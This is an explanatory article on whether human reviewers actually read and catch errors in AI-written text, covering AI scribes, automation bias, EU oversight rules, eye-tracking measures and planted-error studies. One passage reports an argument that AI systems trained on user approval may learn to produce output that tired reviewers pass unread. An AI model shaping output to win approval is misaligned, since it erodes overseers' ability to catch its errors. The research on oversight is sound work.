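# Do People Read AI-Generated Text Closely Enough to Catch Its Errors?

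## What does a person have to do to catch an error in AI-written text?

In human review of AI-generated text, a reviewer reads what a language model has written and decides whether to accept, correct or reject it before anyone relies on it. A language model is a program trained on very large collections of text to produce more, and it can write false statements as smoothly as true ones. Doctors review notes that software drafts from their consultations, and anyone who uses a chatbot's answer does the same job informally. Lawmakers, employers and AI companies rely on reviewers to find mistakes. Researchers have tested whether reviewers find them, using eye trackers, reading times, usage records, surveys and texts with errors added on purpose.

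Suppose a patient tells his doctor that he does not take a blood thinner. An AI scribe, a program that listens to the consultation and drafts the clinical note, writes that he does. The rest of the note is correct and reads much as the doctor would have written it. She scrolls through it before the next appointment and signs. A Welsh health board warns of this kind of error, in which a note swaps "does" and "does not". Its warning appears in one of the 74 official documents related to AI scribes that Atiku (2026) analysed in *Regulating the drafting fiction*.

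### Four steps

To catch the mistake, the doctor has to read the sentence about the blood thinner, notice that it may be wrong, check it, and act on what she finds. Checking takes more than reading, because she has to compare the sentence with a source, the original request, or her own knowledge.

Any of these steps can fail even if the others succeed. If she skims the medication section, she won't see the error, however well she remembers the conversation. If she reads every word, she may still not doubt the sentence, because many of her patients take blood thinners and it would be plausible in any of their notes. If she does doubt it, she may rely on her memory, which has blurred after a morning of patients, instead of opening the recording that would settle the matter. If she does open the recording, she may correct the medication list but leave the same mistake in the treatment plan further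 down. Software can also prevent the last step by filing a note before anyone has looked at it. Atiku reports that Ontario's privacy commissioner foresaw this problem and wants scribes to flag unreviewed content and block its disclosure until a clinician has verified it.

The steps can happen in a different order. A clerk who compares every drug in every note with the pharmacy record will find the error without first suspecting it. Few people work that way because it takes so long. Noticing something suspicious lets a reviewer verify a handful of statements instead of all of them, but a fluent draft has few visible signs of error.

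People can miss a problem even when the evidence is on the screen, as an experiment on hiring scores, not text, shows. In *Michael is better than Mehmet* (Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, 2024), 260 people chose job candidates with the help of editable scores that seemed to come from an algorithm. One group saw racially biased scores. When asked directly, about 60% of that group said they had not noticed the bias, yet the group as a whole changed more scores than the people who saw unbiased ones. Some may have corrected individual scores that looked wrong without noticing the pattern, but it is hard to tell how much of the correcting this explains, because those who changed more scores were also more likely to have noticed the bias. Researchers therefore need more than one measure. Gaze recordings provide evidence about reading, while only a count of corrected errors covers the whole process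 from reading to correction.

### Kinds of error

The work a reviewer has to do also depends on the kind of error. The table sorts errors by what it takes to catch them, with clinical examples.

| Kind of error | Example | What the reviewer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction within the text | The note lists no allergies, then rules out penicillin because of an allergy | The text, and a memory of the earlier sentence |
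| Conflict with a source | The note has the patient taking a drug that he denied taking | The recording, or a reliable memory of the visit |
| Breach of the request | The doctor asked for a letter in plain language and got one full of abbreviations | The request |
| False statement about the world | The letter gives a maximum dose that is too high | Medical knowledge or a reference work |
| Omission | The patient mentioned chest pain and the note leaves it out | An independent idea of what belongs in the note |

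Careful reading alone is enough only to catch a contradiction within the text. For every other error in the table, the reviewer has to check the text against something outside it, even if that is only her own memory, and the right thing to check differs from case to case. A reviewer who compares a summary with its source will miss a false statement that the summary repeated faithfully, and she will flag a true statement that the source never made. For statements about the world, a specialist may spot a wrong dose at once, but a person who asked a chatbot because she did not know the answer has no knowledge to check it against.

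An omission leaves no wrong word for a reader to notice. If an AI-written note leaves out a patient's chest pain, the doctor can't catch the error just by rereading the note. She has to recall the visit or use a checklist, then search the note for what she expects to find.

The warnings Atiku collected from Australia's health safety commission cover several of these kinds of error. The commission says scribes can fabricate a diagnosis, omit or add treatment steps, and confuse "medication" with "mediation". The word swap will often produce an odd sentence that an attentive reader may notice, but an invented diagnosis can read naturally. A catch rate, the share of errors that reviewers notice or correct, therefore means little unless we know which kind of error the researchers planted.

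### Over-reliance and automation bias

Over-reliance is the acceptance of AI output that is wrong. The word describes an outcome and leaves its cause open: the doctor who signed the note may have been in a hurry, or may have checked and trusted a bad memory. Automation bias is one possible cause. A person shows it when she uses a machine's output in place of her own search for information, and so misses the machine's errors or adopts them. Mosier and colleagues, whose definition Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach quote, wrote of automated cues becoming "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". They separated two results. In an omission error, people fail to notice a problem because the machine did not detect it. In a commission error, they follow the machine when it is wrong. (An omission error is thus a lapse by the person, and an omission is a gap in the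 text, though a gap in the text is a good way to bring on the lapse.)

The idea of automation bias is older than language models. According to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, researchers first described it in aviation and later found it in clinical decision support, software that suggests diagnoses or treatments. Sánchez thinks the clearest experimental estimate comes from *Automation Bias in Mammography*, by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues. That study appeared in 2023, before AI drafting had become routine, and it concerns images, not text.

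In that experiment, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with the help of what they believed was a new AI system. For each mammogram, the system suggested a BI-RADS category, a standard grade for breast images. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the rest, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists graded 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Accuracy fell from 81.3% to 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% for very experienced ones.

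The size of that drop does not carry over to a real clinic, because the suggestions did not come from an AI system, nearly a third of them were wrong in the main set, and the answers did not affect any patient's care. Sánchez accepts the study as proof that radiologists are susceptible to bad advice, but declines to infer a real-world rate from it. For reviewing text, the study's setup matters more than its percentages. The radiologists had the evidence in front of them the whole time and did not need to find a recording or look anything up, yet most of them still accepted the wrong grade.

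Omission errors also occur in the same field. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez also describes, ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service (NHS) examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The study was small, and its designers deliberately included many AI errors. In another experiment, wrong advice misled physicians about as much when they thought it came from a human expert as when they thought it came from AI.

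It is less certain that fluent prose makes matters worse than a bare grade does. Sánchez finds it plausible that confident language leads people to trust it more than they should, but he found no study that tested this directly. He also suggests, again untested, that a written diagnosis takes more work to check than a flagged spot on an image. A radiologist can inspect the spot in moments, but to check the diagnosis she has to do much of the reasoning needed to produce one. If he is right, checking takes the most effort where the AI seemed to save the most work.

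### Who relies on the reviewer

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of systems that it classes as high-risk. According to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes being able to detect anomalies, interpret the output, and disregard or override it. Providers must also help overseers keep in mind that people can come to trust the output too much or without thinking, a tendency the article calls automation bias. The article sets no standard for how many errors an overseer should catch. It requires separate verification only for systems that identify people remotely from their bodies or faces, where two people must confirm the match, with exceptions for police and border work.

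Article 14 does not yet apply. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), it takes effect on 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses, such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. Most everyday drafting with a chatbot falls outside the high-risk class.

Another part of the Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, is closer to ordinary writing. Organisations that publish AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must label it, unless a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) define human review as a "deliberate examination of the substance of the content" by people who know the subject, with fact-checking as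 the minimum. A spell-check or cursory approval does not qualify. The exemption lapses if an AI system makes substantive changes after the sign-off. To qualify for the exemption, publishers must therefore verify the text, whereas Article 14 mostly requires that verification be possible. However, an outsider cannot tell from the published article how carefully it was reviewed.

Health authorities rely even more on the reviewer. Only 13 of the 74 documents in Atiku's analysis deal with AI scribes directly, but in all of those the AI's note is a draft until a clinician has checked it. A hospital trust in Devon promises patients that clinicians will "always review the notes". Under Australasian guidance, the clinician confirms that the note is "true, accurate, and complete", and NHS England warns adopters about over-reliance and automation bias. Atiku calls this arrangement a "drafting fiction",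 in the sense of a legal fiction, because everyone treats the text as provisional and the clinician's approval then makes it a record she is responsible for.

The same documents are vague about what the clinician should do before approving a note. Few of them state how long a careful review takes or how a clinic should set aside time for it. The professional standards don't specify whether she should compare the note with her memory, the transcript, the audio or the patient's own account, which will expose different errors. Testers in south-west England found mistakes in the summaries of every scribe product they tried, and accuracy shifted as suppliers updated their software. A doctor's past good experience with a tool is therefore weak evidence about its notes today. Atiku worked alone and studied what authorities wrote, without observing clinicians, so some clinics may well have worked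 out their own instructions for review.

Providers of ordinary chatbots disclose in small print that their systems can make mistakes and recommend that people check the answers, as Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. They argue that the burden of oversight now falls almost entirely on users, while the tools users would need for it are "virtually absent".

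### Why an overseer is not the same as oversight

Mitchell and colleagues start from a premise they credit to earlier research, that "the presence of an overseer does not entail reliable oversight". They write about AI agents, which carry out many steps on a user's behalf, but the premise also holds for a one-page draft. An approval shows that somebody acted, but not whether that person read the text, doubted any of it or looked anything up.

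Mitchell and colleagues argue that companies now build and deploy agents in ways that harm human oversight, and that "oversight degrades the overseer". Someone who has to approve one request after another stops paying close attention to them. Over time she also gets less practice at the work itself, so she is less able to judge the output. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation, because the more a system can do, the less prepared its operator is for when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues add that companies train and evaluate their systems partly on users' approval, so if tired reviewers pass whatever is easy to skim, the systems may come to produce more of it.

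One objection they consider is that people will adapt, as they learned to judge search results. They answer that a search engine returns documents for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent asks her to authorise actions while it is still running. That answer is more convincing for agents than for drafts. A reviewer with a finished page is in much the same position as someone with a search result, so if practice helps anywhere, it should help with drafts.

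The evidence for lasting loss of skill is also thinner than the evidence for inattention. Sánchez's position paper gathers other people's findings and reports no experiment of its own. The one direct study of lost skill that Sánchez found was of colonoscopy, not reading. In unaided examinations, nineteen experienced endoscopists in Poland found precancerous growths 28.4% of the time before their clinics introduced AI assistance and 22.4% of the time afterwards. The study covered only the three months before and three months after, and had no control group, so a change in the mix of patients could account for some of the fall.

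## How can researchers tell whether someone has read a text?

Tracking a person's eye movements is the most direct way to find out whether she has read a text. An eye tracker could show whether the doctor who signed the AI scribe's note looked at the sentence about the blood thinner, how long she looked, and whether she went back to it. To find out whether she checked the sentence's accuracy, researchers need other measures, such as logs of what she did on screen and counts of the errors she caught.

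### From eye movements to a record of reading

A reader's eyes move along a line in jumps, with short pauses between them, as Javal first observed in 1878. The jumps are called saccades and the pauses are called fixations. Readers take in most visual information during fixations. They have to jump because vision is sharpest only within about one degree of the point of gaze, or roughly a centimetre on a screen 60 centimetres away.

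*A beginner's guide to eye tracking for psycholinguistic studies of reading* (Schotter and Dillon, 2025) gives typical figures for English. A fixation lasts 200 to 250 milliseconds on average, and a saccade covers seven to nine letters in 20 to 35 milliseconds. Between 10% and 15% of saccades are regressions, which go back to an earlier word. Readers never look directly at about 30% of the words. They skip "the" about half the time and some long, rare words almost never. They may still have read a word they skipped, because they partly recognise it from the edge of their vision while looking at the word before it.

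Most laboratory eye trackers light the eye with infrared and film it. A recording starts with calibration, in which the reader looks at a few dots in known positions and the software calculates how the image of her eye relates to places on the screen. She then looks at more dots so that the researchers can measure the remaining error. In *One Page of Text*, an experiment on different ways of reading a page, Strukelj and Niehorster (2018) repeated the calibration until the error was below one degree.

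The tracker then produces a list of raw gaze points, each with a time and a position. Strukelj and Niehorster collected 120 points a second, and some laboratory trackers collect 2,000. Software groups these points by speed. In their study, a movement that peaked above 40 degrees a second counted as a saccade, and a pause of at least 50 milliseconds counted as a fixation. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, a study of programmers reviewing code, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) describe a fixation as a pause of more than 200 milliseconds. That definition would exclude many ordinary reading pauses, so fixation totals from different studies are hard to compare.

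Next, the researchers assign each fixation to a line of text and to an area of interest, a region of the screen that they measure separately, such as one sentence. They then add up the fixation times in each area to get the usual measures. Suppose the doctor's eyes rest on the blood-thinner sentence for 700 milliseconds on the first pass and for another 400 when she later rereads it. Her dwell time, the total time her gaze rests in that area, is 1,100 milliseconds. If no fixation lands in the area, the researchers can conclude that she skipped the sentence, provided that the software put her fixations on the right line.

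### Fixations on the wrong line

A good eye tracker is accurate, meaning the recorded gaze position is close to the true one, and precise, meaning successive measurements agree closely. *Webcams can be used to study eye movements during reading* (Serrano-Carot, Angele and colleagues) cites an average error of 0.44 to 0.50 degrees, about half a centimetre at normal viewing distance, for one high-quality laboratory tracker.

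An error of that size shifts the recorded gaze by only a letter or two along a line, but a vertical error can move it into a different sentence. Strukelj and Niehorster left a blank line between their lines of text to make tracking easier, which put neighbouring lines about 1.6 degrees apart. Without the blank lines, the gap would have been about 0.8 degrees, and a vertical error of just over 0.4 degrees would have put a fixation closer to the wrong line than to the right one. Most documents and chatbot windows don't have these blank lines.

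The error also varies over the page. Suppose lines are 40 pixels apart and the recorded gaze sinks two pixels further below its true position with every line. On line 4 the error is 8 pixels, so the common rule that assigns each fixation to the nearest line still picks the right one. On line 12 the error is 24 pixels, and the rule assigns the fixation to line 13. A doctor who looked at a mistake on line 12 could therefore be recorded as never having looked at it, and a doctor who never looked at a mistake on line 13 could be recorded as having done so.

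Some correction methods rely on the order of the fixations and work best when people read line by line from top to bottom, so they are poorly suited to a reviewer who jumps between the medication list and the treatment plan to compare them. *Sure About That Line?* (Kaltenberger, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that instead calculates the probability that a fixation belongs to each line. The calculation uses the fixation's distance from the line and the way skilled readers usually move: 85% of the time to another spot on the same line, 10% to the next line and 3% back to the previous one. When no line is probable enough, the software leaves the fixation where it was. The method reached a median accuracy of about 95% on recordings of children, who reread a lot, but correction by hand is still more accurate than the algorithms.

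Many eye trackers also record a shift in gaze when the pupil widens, even if the eye has not moved. *The impact of the pupil size artifact on pupil-based eye-tracking data* (Culemann, Heine and Hooge, 2026) measured this error in reading tasks. Pupils widen in dim light and during mental effort, so a reviewer who thinks hard about a sentence might appear to look slightly away from it.

Webcams let people take part from home, but they track gaze considerably less accurately. They have no infrared lamp and depend on the light in the room. Most take 30 images a second, so a whole saccade can fall between two images. WebGazer, a program that tracks gaze inside a web browser, had an average error of 4.17 degrees in its developers' own test, or more than four centimetres at 60 centimetres from the screen. Blakey, Katsigiannis and Ramzan (2025), in *A study on the impact of different components*,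 measured errors of 3.42 centimetres for WebGazer and 2.26 centimetres for a system they built. If lines of text are 0.7 centimetres apart, even the smaller error spans three lines.

Webcam data can still be useful when combined across many readers. When Serrano-Carot and colleagues recorded the same readers with a webcam and a laboratory tracker, the gaze positions from the two devices correlated at about 0.8, and the webcam data also showed signs that people look longer at rare words. Data from people's own webcams at home were much poorer but still showed this effect. Such recordings can show which part of a chatbot's answer a group of users tends to look at, but they are weak evidence that a particular user read a particular sentence.

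### Reading, skimming and proofreading

People's eyes move differently over a page depending on why they are reading it. Strukelj and Niehorster asked 60 Swedish speakers to read 146-word pages normally, read them thoroughly, skim them, or check them for spelling errors. Skimmers made longer jumps and shorter pauses than normal readers and skipped more words. People checking spelling made shorter jumps and longer pauses and skipped fewer words. Thorough readers spent more time on the page and reread more of it.

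Soltan, Warrington and colleagues (2025), in *Reading and skimming clinical information*, compared how 28 medical students read and skimmed short descriptions of patients. When reading for comprehension, the students read 202 words a minute and made 83 fixations and 27 regressions per description. When skimming, they covered 471 words a minute and made 38 fixations and 11 regressions. Differences this large make it fairly easy to tell skimming from reading, at least when people follow instructions in a laboratory.

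It is harder to tell whether a slow reader is attending to the meaning. Readers who were checking spelling spent more time on the page than normal readers, yet they scored about 0.7 points lower on five comprehension questions, a drop as large as the skimmers'. The pages contained no spelling errors. Strukelj and Niehorster avoid the word "proofreading" for this task because it can also mean looking for faulty logic or wrong facts. A reviewer who polishes the wording of an AI draft may likewise spend a long time on a false sentence without considering whether it is true.

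Rereading is a better sign that a reader has noticed a problem with the content. In another of Soltan and colleagues' experiments, 20 medical students read statements that were either correct or false, such as one that type 2 diabetes can cause bruising around the eyes. During careful reading, the students spent 2.1 seconds rereading false statements and 1.7 seconds rereading correct ones. When they skimmed, the times were 0.53 and 0.45 seconds, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. First-pass reading times did not differ in either case, so measuring only the first pass would have missed the effect. Because the students did not have to judge whether the statements were true, their rereading shows that some statements were hard to reconcile with what they knew, but not that they had identified an error.

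Researchers also disagree about what individual gaze measures mean. Khojah and colleagues use short saccades as a sign of thorough review, although they note that difficult material can shorten saccades too. *GazeCopilot* (Elfares, Çalıklı and Khamis, 2025), which describes a coding assistant that responds to programmers' gaze, treats short saccades and long fixations as signs that a programmer is struggling. Both studies concern code, which people read less linearly than prose. Neither interpretation of short saccades fits Strukelj and Niehorster's results for prose very well. Their thorough readers made slightly longer saccades than their normal readers, perhaps because jumps back to earlier passages raised the average. A single gaze measure is therefore weak evidence of careful review unless comprehension scores or caught errors support it.

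### Cheaper measures

Organisations that use AI drafts can log what reviewers do on screen or ask them whether they read the text. Most will never use eye trackers.

| Measure | What it records | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Review time | The time between the appearance of a text and the decision about it | What the reviewer did in that time |
| Scrolling | Which parts of a long text came onto the screen | Whether she looked at them, and everything about a text that fits on one screen |
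| Mouse position | Where the pointer was | Where she looked while her hand was still |
| Copy and paste | Passages she moved, perhaps into a search engine | Checks from memory or on paper, and whether she read what she copied |
| Edits | What she changed | Sentences she checked and left alone |
| Self-report | What she remembers and is willing to say | Lapses she did not notice |

Review time is the easiest of these to collect, and it can rule out a full reading. A typical reader takes close to 250 milliseconds a word, according to *Why do readers fail to notice word transpositions, omissions, and repetitions?* (Huang and Staub, 2021), a review of research on overlooked errors. That is about 240 words a minute, so a 300-word reply takes about 75 seconds. To finish the reply in 15 seconds, a reviewer would have to read 1,200 words a minute, more than twice the speed at which Soltan and colleagues'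 students skimmed. Her eyes could also make only about 60 fixations in that time, while a reader who skips 30% of the words needs about 210.

A reviewer who approves a text after 90 seconds had time to read all of it but may not have done so. She may have spent most of the time in another window, or read the opening closely and ignored the rest. Even if she read every word, she had only 15 seconds left to look anything up. The measured time also depends on when timing starts. Many chatbots display an answer as they generate it, so a user who reads along may be nearly finished when the last word appears. If timing starts only then, a careful reader will look like someone who clicked without reading.

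Researchers sometimes use mouse movements as a stand-in for gaze, but some people follow the text with the pointer and others leave it in a corner. The webcam eye tracker WebGazer continually recalibrates itself on the assumption that users look where they move and click the mouse, so some of the agreement between its gaze data and the mouse data comes from the calibration.

Edits come closer to what employers care about. A corrected dose shows that the reviewer caught that error, but an unchanged draft may come from a reviewer who checked every line and found nothing wrong, or from one who read none of it. Many edits affect only style, so a heavily edited text can still contain all of its false statements. Researchers learn more from logs when they combine several kinds of action, and they have used such combinations to predict which users will accept wrong answers.

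People who report that they always check a text are describing their intentions as much as their behaviour. They can't observe their own eye movements, because vision is largely suppressed during a saccade, so they can say whether they meant to read carefully but not which words they skipped. They may also overrate their skill: *Metacognition and proofreading* (2016) notes that many people have high confidence in their ability to detect errors in writing. Surveys are still the only practical way to ask thousands of workers about their habits, and they can reveal reasons for not checking that logs don't record.

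### Planted errors

To calculate a catch rate, researchers need to know how many errors a text contains. Nobody knows this for ordinary AI output, because any count leaves out the errors that everybody missed. Researchers get around this by planting errors in a text they have already checked.

In a careful study, researchers write a correct and an incorrect version of each sentence and give them to different readers. If readers flag the incorrect version more often, the cause can't be an unfamiliar topic or an unusually long sentence. Soltan and colleagues also recombined the beginnings and endings of their statements so that the true and false sets contained comparable words. Researchers must also decide whether catching an error means underlining the sentence, answering a question about it or correcting it, which are increasingly demanding tests. Some studies plant errors but don't score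 whether readers catch them. Khojah and colleagues put faults into their code to make the review realistic, but told the programmers that their performance would not be assessed. Their experiment can show where reviewers looked, but not how many of the faults they caught.

The main weakness of planted errors is that they can change the behaviour under study. Readers will look for mistakes if they are told a text contains them, and will become suspicious if they find three in the first paragraph. Huang and Staub describe an experiment by Gibson and colleagues in which participants were less inclined to treat an odd sentence as a slip and mentally correct it when many of the surrounding sentences were implausible. A text in which every tenth sentence is wrong may therefore keep people more alert than a tool that makes one serious mistake a week. Invented mistakes may also be easier or harder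 to spot than a language model's, depending on how researchers choose them.

### Why the catch rate is not enough

A reviewer can catch every error in a text by flagging every sentence as wrong. To see whether she can tell wrong sentences from correct ones, researchers compare her hit rate, the share of wrong sentences she flags, with her false-alarm rate, the share of correct sentences she flags.

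| | Reader A | Reader B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong sentences flagged, out of 10 | 6 | 8 |
| Right sentences flagged, out of 90 | 9 | 25 |
| Hit rate | 60% | 80% |
| False-alarm rate | 10% | 28% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Response bias (c) | 0.5 | −0.1 |

The last two rows come from signal detection theory, a statistical model of decisions under uncertainty. The model assumes that every sentence arouses some suspicion, and that the reader flags a sentence when her suspicion exceeds a threshold. Wrong sentences arouse more suspicion on average than correct ones, but the two groups overlap because some errors look plausible and some true statements look odd. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d prime"), is the distance between the two groups' average suspicion, measured in standard deviations. It describes how well she tells the groups apart, regardless of how readily she flags sentences. Response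 bias describes how readily she flags them, which depends on her threshold.

Sensitivity is d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate). The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 60% becomes 0.25 and 10% becomes −1.28. Reader A's sensitivity is 0.25 − (−1.28), or about 1.5, and reader B's is 0.84 − (−0.59), or about 1.4. Someone who flagged sentences at random would score about zero. A common measure of response bias, c, is minus half the sum of the same two z values. It is positive for a reader who is reluctant to flag sentences and negative for one who flags them readily.

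Reader B catches two more errors than reader A, but she is no better at telling errors from correct statements. She has a lower threshold for flagging a sentence, so she also raises 16 more false alarms. The false alarms waste only her time if she looks up all 33 sentences she flagged, eight of which contain errors. But if she deletes them all, she will lose 25 correct statements.

With only 10 planted errors, these figures are rough. If reader A had caught one more, her d′ would have risen from 1.5 to 1.8, a bigger change than the gap between the two readers. A hit rate of 0% or 100% makes z infinite, so researchers have to adjust such scores. They therefore need many sentences or many readers before they can say that one group reviews better than another.

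The distinction matters when a study tests a way to improve review. A warning that AI makes mistakes may make people who review like A review like B. The catch rate would rise from 60% to 80%, and the warning would seem to have improved review, though it had only made people more willing to object.

### What proofreaders miss

Psychologists were planting errors in sentences well before language models existed. Huang and Staub summarise an experiment in which people read sentences such as "Amanda jumped off the the swing" while a tracker recorded their eye movements. After each test sentence, they said whether anything was wrong with it. The researchers mixed in twice as many ordinary sentences with comprehension questions so that people would not treat the task as proofreading. Readers noticed a repeated noun about 90% of the time, a missing "the" 67% of the time and a repeated "the" 46%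 of the time. In a very similar experiment, readers noticed about 86% of swaps between neighbouring words.

People could spot all of these errors from the text on the screen, without outside knowledge. Even so, the catch rate, or share of errors noticed, was nearly twice as high for one kind of error as for another. Slower readers noticed more swapped words, but the correlation was modest (0.34), and people did not read the sentences where they missed an error any faster than their own usual pace.

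Whether people check their own writing less well than someone else's bears directly on AI drafts. *The Generation Effect in Reading and Proofreading* (Daneman and Stainton, 1993) found that students detected fewer errors in essays they had written than in other people's. This may be because writers know what the text should say and so see what they expect. *Revisiting the Self-Generation Effect in Proofreading* (Burgoyne and colleagues, 2022) tested for this effect again with eye tracking. The first experiment did not find it. In the second, students studied their own text until it was very familiar, but the difference was weak and not statistically significant.

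It is therefore uncertain whether people are worse at checking their own work, and whether having a machine write the draft would help. It is also unclear whether an AI draft should count as the user's own work or someone else's. The user did not write the sentences, but if she supplied the facts and the outline, she knows what the text should say almost as well as an author would.

Burgoyne and colleagues also found that students who made more fixations and spent more time found more errors. The students caught misspellings more often than real words in the wrong place, and wrong content words more often than wrong function words such as "of" and "the". Language models rarely misspell anything, so skill at finding typing errors is a poor guide to how well someone will review a model's drafts.

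### Looking without noticing

Eye tracking relies on the assumption that people are thinking about the word they are looking at, which psychologists call the eye–mind link. Schotter and Dillon describe good evidence for it, namely that readers slow down at rare words and at words that make no sense in context. But these findings are averages over many readers and sentences, so readers could still have looked at many words without taking them in.

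Readers can look directly at both words of the repeated "the" without noticing the error. Some missed it because their eyes skipped one of the words, but when they fixated both, they still noticed the repetition only 66% of the time. Huang and Staub also could not distinguish the eye movements of readers who missed the error from those of people reading the correct sentence. Brain recordings might show a reaction that eye movements do not, but nobody had run that test when Huang and Staub wrote.

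Seventeen beginning readers, aged seven and eight, gave an even clearer example. They read slowly and often looked directly at both words when "the" was repeated. Yet they reported an error in 18% of the sentences with a repeated "the" and in about 17% of the correct ones, so they could barely tell the two apart. They understood the ordinary sentences well and spotted 70% of repeated nouns, so they were not careless.

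People make reading-like eye movements even when there is nothing to read. In *Are the differences between intra-line and return-sweep fixation durations*, participants moved their eyes along lines of z's as well as lines of text. In both tasks, they made fixations and swept back to the start of each new line. Within a line, fixations averaged 248 milliseconds on the z's and 216 on the text.

If the eye tracker shows that the doctor's gaze rested on every word of the blood-thinner sentence, she may have understood and believed it, or she may have been thinking about the next patient. To show that she checked the sentence, researchers need evidence that she compared it with something, such as the recording she opened or the correction she made. If she checked it against her memory and found it right, she may have left no such evidence.

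## How do people read AI answers when checking is not their task?

Most people who ask a chatbot a question want to learn something, and nobody has told them to look for mistakes in the answer. If they skip a sentence, they will miss any error in it. Eye-tracking studies have recorded where such readers look during chatbot conversations and web searches, and while they choose the better of two answers. None of these studies counted how many errors people caught.

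### Chatbot answers

Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, used people's own webcams to track their gaze while they talked to chatbots. The participants were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Each worker picked a topic from a list of Wikipedia titles that most people would have heard of but not know much about, then asked at least three questions and spent at least 90 seconds on the conversation. The website showed workers either one answer at a time or two side by side, from models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.3. They said which answers they preferred and, at the end, wrote a short summary of the conversation. About ten times a second, the site recorded which characters their gaze and mouse pointer were on.

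The resulting dataset, IFLLM, contains 1,336 interactions from 59 workers. On average, the workers looked more at the early part of an answer than at the rest. They reached the end of a short answer quickly and then went back over it. With longer answers, they spent more of the session near the beginning and moved forward more slowly. Chang and colleagues rescaled every session to the same length before averaging, so these results show shares of a session rather than time in seconds. Workers may have advanced slowly because they read the opening carefully or because they lost interest in the rest. Either way, a mistake at the end of a long answer would probably have received less attention than one at the start.

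Sessions varied widely around this average. Many gaze paths jumped back and forth, and few looked alike. Chang and colleagues sorted the paths with a clustering algorithm and found that some workers read at a steady rate to the end, while others read up to a point and then returned to what they had already seen. In one group of sessions, the worker barely read the answer at all. The clusters are weak evidence of how common such sessions are among ordinary users, partly because of which workers remained in the data.

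Chang and colleagues filtered their participants twice. Before a session, workers calibrated the eye tracker and could continue only if it then scored at least 70% for accuracy. This threshold made the dataset larger but lowered its quality somewhat, and the recordings are too coarse to show reliably whether a worker looked at a particular sentence.

The second filter concerned reading itself. Of the 83 workers who took part, 39 fell below a cutoff because their gaze landed on the answers too rarely or, on average, did not get past the first 30% of the text. Chang and colleagues then examined the workers' summaries and removed 24 people whose summaries were weak or noncommittal, along with 9.4% of the tasks. (They give 1,336 both as the number of tasks that all 83 workers completed and as the size of the final dataset, so it is unclear whether the figure includes the removed tasks.)

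These exclusions make sense in a study of preferences, since someone who has not read an answer has no real opinion of it. But they also removed many of the people who seemed to read least, and some of the answers that remained had still barely been read. The 39 workers below the cutoff may include careful readers, because poor tracking can make a careful reader look inattentive.

Crowd workers also have different incentives from ordinary users. They earn more per hour if they skim, but these workers had a reason to read, because they knew that a webcam was tracking their eyes and that they would have to summarise the conversation. Just 27 of them completed 80% of the tasks, so the averages mostly describe the habits of those 27 people.

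The mouse pointer followed workers' gaze closely in medium and long answers, which they had to scroll, but only weakly in short ones. Chang and colleagues had encouraged the workers to move the pointer to wherever they were looking. Without that encouragement, the match would probably be looser, so a company that simply logs mouse movements would have to be more careful about treating them as a record of reading.

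Checking took longer in a later part of the same project, in which Chang and colleagues asked other workers to judge pairs of answers for accuracy, among other qualities. The answers came from Llama 3.2 3B, a small model whose errors are noticeable when someone looks for them. The researchers considered these errors hard to spot at first glance, so they told the workers to look up one claim from each answer on the internet. The whole task, including the ratings, took about ten minutes per pair and left every other claim unverified. In the main study, a worker could ask three questions, read the answers and move on after a minute and a half.

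### AI summaries in search results

Many people now read AI-written text without opening a chatbot, because search engines place an AI summary above the usual list of links. *An Eye Tracking Study* (Allawati, McKay and colleagues, 2026) used a laboratory eye tracker to measure how people divide their attention on such a page. The tracker was accurate to within a degree, which is easily enough to distinguish looking at the summary from looking at the links.

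Thirty-six people, most of them young and highly educated, completed ten search tasks at a university in Melbourne. Each task began with a short scenario, such as wondering how much the average American gives to charity. Participants then saw a copy of a Google results page with an AI summary at the top and ten ordinary results below it. They could open the results and had no time limit.

On an average page, participants' fixations totaled 46 seconds. They spent 27.3 seconds on the AI summary and 14.8 on the ordinary search results, although the results contained 2.8 times as many words. That comes to 170 milliseconds per word for the summary and 34 for the results. The first of the ten results drew the most attention, but still only about 100 milliseconds per word.

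In ordinary reading, native English speakers spent an average of 193 and 200 milliseconds per word in the two collections of eye-tracking data that Cekini, Biondi and colleagues (2026) used in *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing*. At 170 milliseconds per word, the people in Melbourne spent nearly enough time on the summaries to have read them in full, but they spent far too little time on the results to have read them all. Their time on the summaries varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 107 milliseconds per word, so some may have read the summary twice while others only skimmed it.

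People may also rely less on the summary when they want to understand something than when they want a fact. When participants needed to find a fact, they spent 32.9 seconds on the summary and 13.5 on the results. When they needed to understand something, they spent 25.9 and 18.5 seconds, a difference that chance could explain. The finding is tentative because the ten tasks were not evenly divided among the task types.

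Google's real summaries contain links to their sources. Allawati and colleagues removed the links because they complicated the eye tracking, so participants could not trace a claim in the summary to its source. They could still compare the summary with the ordinary results, and some said they did. One participant trusted the AI but wrote, "I do double-check with the traditional search results to confirm the information." Of the 33 people who answered questions about trust, eight mentioned the need to check AI summaries. Four were concerned that the summary did not cite its sources, which was a result of removing the links for the experiment.

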